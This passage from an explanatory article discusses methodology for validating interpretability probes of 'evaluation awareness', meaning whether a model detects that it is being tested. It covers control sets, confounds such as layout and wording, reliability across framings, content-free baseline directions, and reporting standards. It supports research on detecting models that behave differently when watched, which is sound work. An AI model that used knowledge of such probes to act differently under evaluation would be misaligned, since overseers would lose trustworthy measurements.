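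Attribution is more useful here for generating hypotheses about confounds. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that probes may capture style, and the comparison feature suggests a specific test. A researcher could write some questions that compare two options but need only one fact, such as "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris or Lyon?", and others that need several facts but contain no comparison. If the probe scored the first kind higher, its response to comparisons would be stronger than any response to reasoning.

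## How is a control set itself checked?

A control set can be faulty too. Suppose a researcher tests whether her evaluation probe only detects layout. She uses the kind of reversed pairing suggested earlier, with 150 chat messages that mention an examiner and 150 multiple-choice questions that students pasted in for homework help. On these texts, a probe that detects evaluation should have an AUROC near 1, and one that detects only layout should have an AUROC near 0.

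She should check the set before she runs the probe on it. Otherwise she may look for faults only if she dislikes the score.

### Relabelling the texts blind

First, at least two people who know neither the hypothesis nor the intended labels read the texts in random order and say, for each one, whether somebody is testing the model. Suppose they say yes for all the examiner messages, but also for 50 of the 150 homework questions, because a teacher will mark the answers. If we pair each examiner message with each homework question, a detector that agrees with the readers perfectly would score the examiner message higher in two thirds of the pairs and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.83 instead of 1.

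If the set fails this check, the concept doesn't differ between the groups as intended, so a high or low probe score is hard to interpret. The researcher can replace the homework with questions for a pub quiz, or drop the disputed texts, as long as she does so before seeing any scores. If the readers disagree with one another rather than with her, the concept probably needs a clearer definition. Reading every text also catches accidents such as the leaked answers in Devbunova's rewritten prompts.

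### Searching for other differences

Next, she looks for anything else that separates the two groups. A classifier trained on the surface properties of the control set will separate them easily, because she gave them opposite layouts. She can learn more by training such a classifier on the probe's original training data and applying it to the control set. If layout is the main surface cue, the classifier's AUROC should be near 0. If it is 0.8, another cue, perhaps a word like "assess", predicts the same label in both datasets, and a probe could pass the test by detecting that cue. She would then need to rewrite the texts.

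A widely used dataset can fail this check because its wording reveals the labels. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël examined 400 prompts that researchers have used to score evaluation probes. A classifier using 725 word counts separated held-out evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with an average of 0.515 when Noël shuffled the labels. Words such as "choice" and "say" marked the evaluation prompts, which are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while "write" and "message" marked the deployment prompts, which are real user requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, so matching the prompts by length would not have removed the difference in wording.

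### Detectors with known answers

A positive control is a detector that should succeed, which in this example could be a language model that classifies each text by whether an examiner will grade the reply. The researcher can also test her code by adding a fixed vector to the activations of one group. If both groups' scores along that vector had the same normal distribution beforehand, shifting one group by two standard deviations should give an AUROC of about Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92.

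If the positive control fails, either the texts don't express the concept clearly or the code has a fault, such as misaligned labels or a flipped sign. A low score would then not be evidence against the probe. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for interpretability methods. Before using a method on an opaque network, researchers would show that it recovers a known mechanism, for example in a transformer that the program Tracr has compiled from human-written code.

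A negative control is a detector that should fail. A rule that gives 1 to any text with lettered options and 0 to all others should have an AUROC of 0 on this set. If it gets 0.5, the set doesn't reverse the link between layout and evaluation, and a probe's success on the set would not rule out that it detects layout. Random directions are another negative control and should score close to 0.5. If their scores vary widely, as they did on Yen's biographies, a high score is weak evidence.

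### Enough texts, and a sealed test set

With 150 texts in each group, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of 0.033. The researcher could distinguish an AUROC of about 0.59 from chance with a power of 0.8 at the 5% level. To distinguish 0.55 from chance, she would need about 520 texts in each group, and more if many of them share a template. If the set is too small, an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't show that the probe fails to detect the concept.

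Finally, she develops the analysis on some of the texts and leaves the rest unopened. Before opening the rest, she writes down which layer she will use, how she will average over tokens, and which results would count against the hypothesis. If she changes any of this afterwards, she needs new texts.

This precaution changed a recommendation in Noël's paper. An earlier version advised researchers to ignore a model's first and last layers, but Noël had chosen that rule using the outcome it was supposed to improve. Noël then predicted the direction of the effect before testing the rule on new wordings. The estimated change in reliability ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, so Noël withdrew the advice.

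### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

A set can pass all these checks and still express the concept in only one way. Noël's main experiment measures how much this matters. Researchers have used concept vectors like that of Heidari and colleagues to compare models of different sizes, with conflicting results. Chaudhary and colleagues reported that larger models score higher, with a correlation of +0.600 over 15 models, while Manek reported a negative relationship over 11 models.

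Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, and crossed them to get 36 pairs. Both sides of each pair contained identical task text, so only the framings could produce a difference. Each pair gave one concept vector per layer, which Noël used to score the 400 prompts described above. The reported score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across layers, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

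The table shows three of the pairs for four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which supervisors monitor the session as part of a trial. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of parameter count.

| Deployment framing | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in the middle of a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
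| A production service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could conclude that evaluation awareness rises with size, falls with size or has no linear relationship with it, depending on how they chose to describe ordinary use. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for the other 15, and it ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. The correlations in both published studies lie within that range.

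Correlations over four models are fragile. In the last row, for example, the three larger models have almost the same score, so the negative correlation depends entirely on the smallest. The mixture of signs is also weak evidence on its own, because even if the slopes were pure noise, there would be about an 83% chance that every evaluation framing had both positive and negative correlations among its six deployment partners.

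Noël therefore split the scoring prompts into random halves and estimated each pair's slope on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set. This is good evidence that the slopes come from the wordings and not from the choice of scoring prompts, but four models are still too few to establish a trend with size.

Noël also discloses that the first version of this analysis used a different criterion. It required the sign of the slope to agree between halves at least 75% of the time, but the signs agreed only 70% of the time. Noël then tested only the quarter of wordings with the steepest slopes against a 90% cut-off, which they passed, although none of the slopes had changed. The final version treats those figures only as description and relies on the 0.874.

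The vectors themselves also depend on wording. Noël found that two vectors built from the same pair of framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while vectors from different pairs averaged 0.3749. Even a single task text gave nearly the same vector as the full set (0.9925), so adding more texts within one wording changes the vector very little. About 27% of the variance in the vectors was common to all the wordings, which could reflect evaluation itself or something else that the framings share.

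### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for behavioural measurements, provides a way to plan for this problem. It treats each choice in a measurement as a *facet* and estimates how much each facet contributes to the variance in scores. Here, the facets are the wording and the scoring prompts (items), which Noël divided into four blocks. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance.

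That percentage alone doesn't show whether the models can be ranked. If a wording raises every model's score by the same amount, it adds variance but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking suffers when a wording raises some models' scores more than others', which is an interaction between model and wording. For *k* wordings and *n* blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

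*Eρ*² = *σ*²ₘ / (*σ*²ₘ + *σ*²ₘw/*k* + *σ*²ₘᵢ/*n* + *σ*²ᵣ/*kn*).

Here *σ*²ₘ is the variance between models after averaging over all wordings and items, *σ*²ₘw and *σ*²ₘᵢ are the variances from the interaction of model with wording and of model with item, and *σ*²ᵣ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that differences in the averages reflect only the models, and a common target is 0.80. With one wording and the existing items, Noël obtained 0.018.

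There are two ways to collect more data, and each has a limit:

- **More items.** The researcher keeps one wording (*k* = 1) and lets *n* grow without bound. The last two terms vanish, and the reliability approaches *σ*²ₘ/(*σ*²ₘ + *σ*²ₘw) = 0.021.
- **More wordings.** She keeps the four blocks of items (*n* = 4) and lets *k* grow without bound. The reliability approaches *σ*²ₘ/(*σ*²ₘ + *σ*²ₘᵢ/4) = 0.541.

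The first limit implies that the interaction of model and wording has about 47 times as much variance as the models themselves, since 1/0.021 − 1 ≈ 47. Adding more items cannot average out this interaction. The second limit is higher and applies only while the items stay the same. By the same formula, reliability would be just above 0.8 with unlimited wordings and four times as many items.

The number of wordings Noël recommends depends on how much models really differ. About nine would give a reliability of 0.80 if the true differences were as large as the published scores suggest. But those scores span 0.102 across the four Qwen2.5 models, while the models' averages over all the wordings span only 0.023. With differences that small, adding wordings alone would never raise reliability to 0.80. A stricter calculation, which treats evaluation and deployment framings as separate facets, requires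 56 evaluation framings. Nine is therefore a reasonable minimum for comparing models, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison.

These estimates are rough because the main ones come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters each. Noël repeated the analysis on two more series of models, whose largest model has 32 billion parameters. The reliabilities below use a slightly different convention from the 0.018 above.

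| Models | Number | Range of correlations with size | Variance due to the model | Reliability with one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +0.999 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +0.995 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The pattern held in all three series, but its size varied a lot. In OLMo-2, 83% of the wordings gave a positive correlation, so a researcher who used only one wording would usually have found the same sign. Noël designed the framings instead of sampling them from prompts that researchers write, and results might vary less across a more uniform collection. The experiment tests a way of measuring evaluation awareness, not whether models have it.

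### Directions without content

A concept vector's score also needs a baseline, and 0 is too low. The score takes the best layer and ignores the sign, so even a meaningless vector will score above 0. Noël measured this baseline by destroying the content of a published vector without changing the rest of the method.

Manek had built that vector from 204 questions, each with two versions that differed in the answer letter. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the activations for the two versions of question *i*, the vector is the average of the differences *aᵢ* − *bᵢ*. Noël multiplied each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging:

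*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), where each *sᵢ* is +1 or −1.

The random signs remove any consistent difference between the two versions, so *d* is a *content-free direction*. Noël made 200 of these for each of four models in each of two prompt formats, because Manek's released code contained both formats with no record of which one produced the published results. On average, the content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, they scored 0.220 and 0.203 in the two formats, compared with 0.190 for the published vector.

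Three of the four models beat their content-free directions by at least two standard deviations in one prompt format, but none did so in both. Which models appeared to have the concept depended on the format. These scores are weak evidence that Manek's vectors contain anything about evaluation, though they don't rule it out.

Geometry helps explain why meaningless directions do so well. Let *δ* be the difference between the average activations of the two groups of scoring prompts, and let *T* be the total variance within the groups, summed over all entries. Along a random direction, the expected squared gap between the group averages, relative to the variance within the groups, is about |*δ*|²/*T*. If the groups differ along many directions, this ratio can be large enough for an arbitrary direction to partly separate them. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer,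 and Noël measured 0.599. It is worse at predicting which models have the highest values.

A content-free direction works as a negative control for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Researchers can make such directions for any vector built from pairs, and should report both the average and the spread of their scores.

### When another analyst would reach a different answer

Published descriptions don't specify which layers to include, whether to average over blank tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, or which characters mark the end of a line. Noël tried 12 combinations of these choices that all fitted one published description. The choice of combination accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than wording or any other component. At one point in the project, changing only the line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

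Studies of *circuits* have found similar problems. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the conclusion depends on the analyst. It used GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven analysis choices in combination, including how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect, using only options from published work. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers matter and how widely the mechanism is spread.

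Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and the rest yielded no circuit that met the size rule. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of statements) attributed the behaviour to a large circuit concentrated in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) attributed it to a small circuit concentrated in late layers.

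Much of this contradiction comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the first statement, and they account for 87% of its occurrences. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the real circuits carry some information. But even with size fixed, two analysts with equally defensible settings would have named different parts of the network in more than a quarter of cases. Mahale tested only one model and one task, so it is unknown whether this holds for others.

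An arbitrary choice can also make two circuits appear to agree. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two versions of a transformer trained on formal proofs, one with 75% of its weights set to zero. They took the ten most important attention heads in each circuit and divided the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one. Many heads had tied scores. When the program broke ties by head number, the overlap was 0.666, which suggests that the two versions share much of their mechanism, but it fell to 0.028 when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

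Other conclusions in the same study were much more stable. The ranking of three training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. One result's sensitivity to the analysis is therefore a poor guide to another's, even in the same study.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a circuit claim is stable enough to include in regulatory documents. The analyst lists all the defensible analyses in advance, runs them, and files the claim only if the most common conclusion accounts for a required share of them, such as 80%. A researcher with a control set could do the same with her choices of layer, averaging and probe. However, someone could raise the share by listing many slight variations of a favoured analysis, so the list needs as much scrutiny as the result.

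### Proposed reporting standards

Several recent proposals would make these choices visible. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes that researchers publish their datasets, thresholds and code in a structured form that lets an auditor recompute the statistics. The proposal also includes tests with randomised labels or weights, and makes negative controls and counterexamples part of the design. Sheng and Fu would also have researchers report the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline. Noël recommends reporting the score for every wording instead of an average, because readers most need to see how scores vary between wordings.

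For probing specifically, Barez and colleagues list six standards:

- include control-task baselines;
- use the simplest probe that works;
- test with an intervention whether the network uses the information;
- report results for all layers as well as the peak;
- distinguish encoding from use;
- show that the findings are stable across random seeds and splits of the data.

A study could meet all six with a single wording and a confounded dataset. Their broader framework does include a paraphrase test, but it gives higher scores for consistency, and a vector that responds to topic could be perfectly consistent when every paraphrase keeps the topic.

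Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to list the assumptions behind their causal claims, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an important one were false. None of the 10 interpretability papers they examined had a section that did this, and neither did any in a larger sample of 30. The larger sample is weak evidence because its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention such a section. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

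Lin and Liu's distinction is still useful for control sets. A high AUROC is a result, but the inference that the probe detects evaluation instead of layout assumes that the two groups differ in no other way that the probe could use. The relabelling and the surface search test parts of that assumption, so a report should give their results alongside the AUROC.

### Confounds that nobody has named

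These checks can make an undiscovered confound less likely but can't exclude one. For any finite collection of texts, some other property will match the concept on every text in the collection and differ from it elsewhere. A detector of that property would get the same scores on the collection as a detector of the concept.

In the researcher's control set, for example, every user who mentions an examiner also mentions that another person will read the reply, so a probe for "somebody else will read this" could pass. She can test that explanation with messages from users who plan to forward the reply to a friend. But the probe might instead be detecting that the reply has consequences for the user. She can only write control sets for explanations that somebody has thought of. This problem also occurs in practice, as the lie probe on Gemma 4 passed tests for three separate confounds and then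 failed on personas.

Random assignment offers some protection against unknown confounds. Suppose a researcher takes 300 ordinary messages and tosses a coin for each one. On heads she adds a sentence about an examiner, and on tails she adds an unrelated sentence of the same length. Any property of the original messages, including one she has never considered, is then equally likely to be in either group. The remaining confounds must come from the added sentences. Noël used identical task texts, which controlled the rest of the prompt even more strictly, and the framings still had a large effect. The best available response is to use many different sentences, preferably by several authors, so that an accidental property of one has little influence.

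The wording of a claim should reflect what remains untested. *Case Study*, a web page that applies a validity framework to probing, contrasts "the model represents X" with the narrower statement that X is linearly decodable from a given layer on a given dataset. A control set justifies a claim somewhat stronger than the narrower statement, because it also rules out a named alternative explanation.

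If the evaluation probe did well, the researcher could write: "At layer 20, the probe separated messages that mention an examiner from messages that do not, with an AUROC of 0.93 across nine wordings. Layout and length do not explain this result. We did not test whether the probe also responds to other readers, or whether the model uses this information." This statement would still be true if a later control set showed that the probe responds to other readers, but the claim "the model knows when it is being evaluated" would have to be withdrawn.
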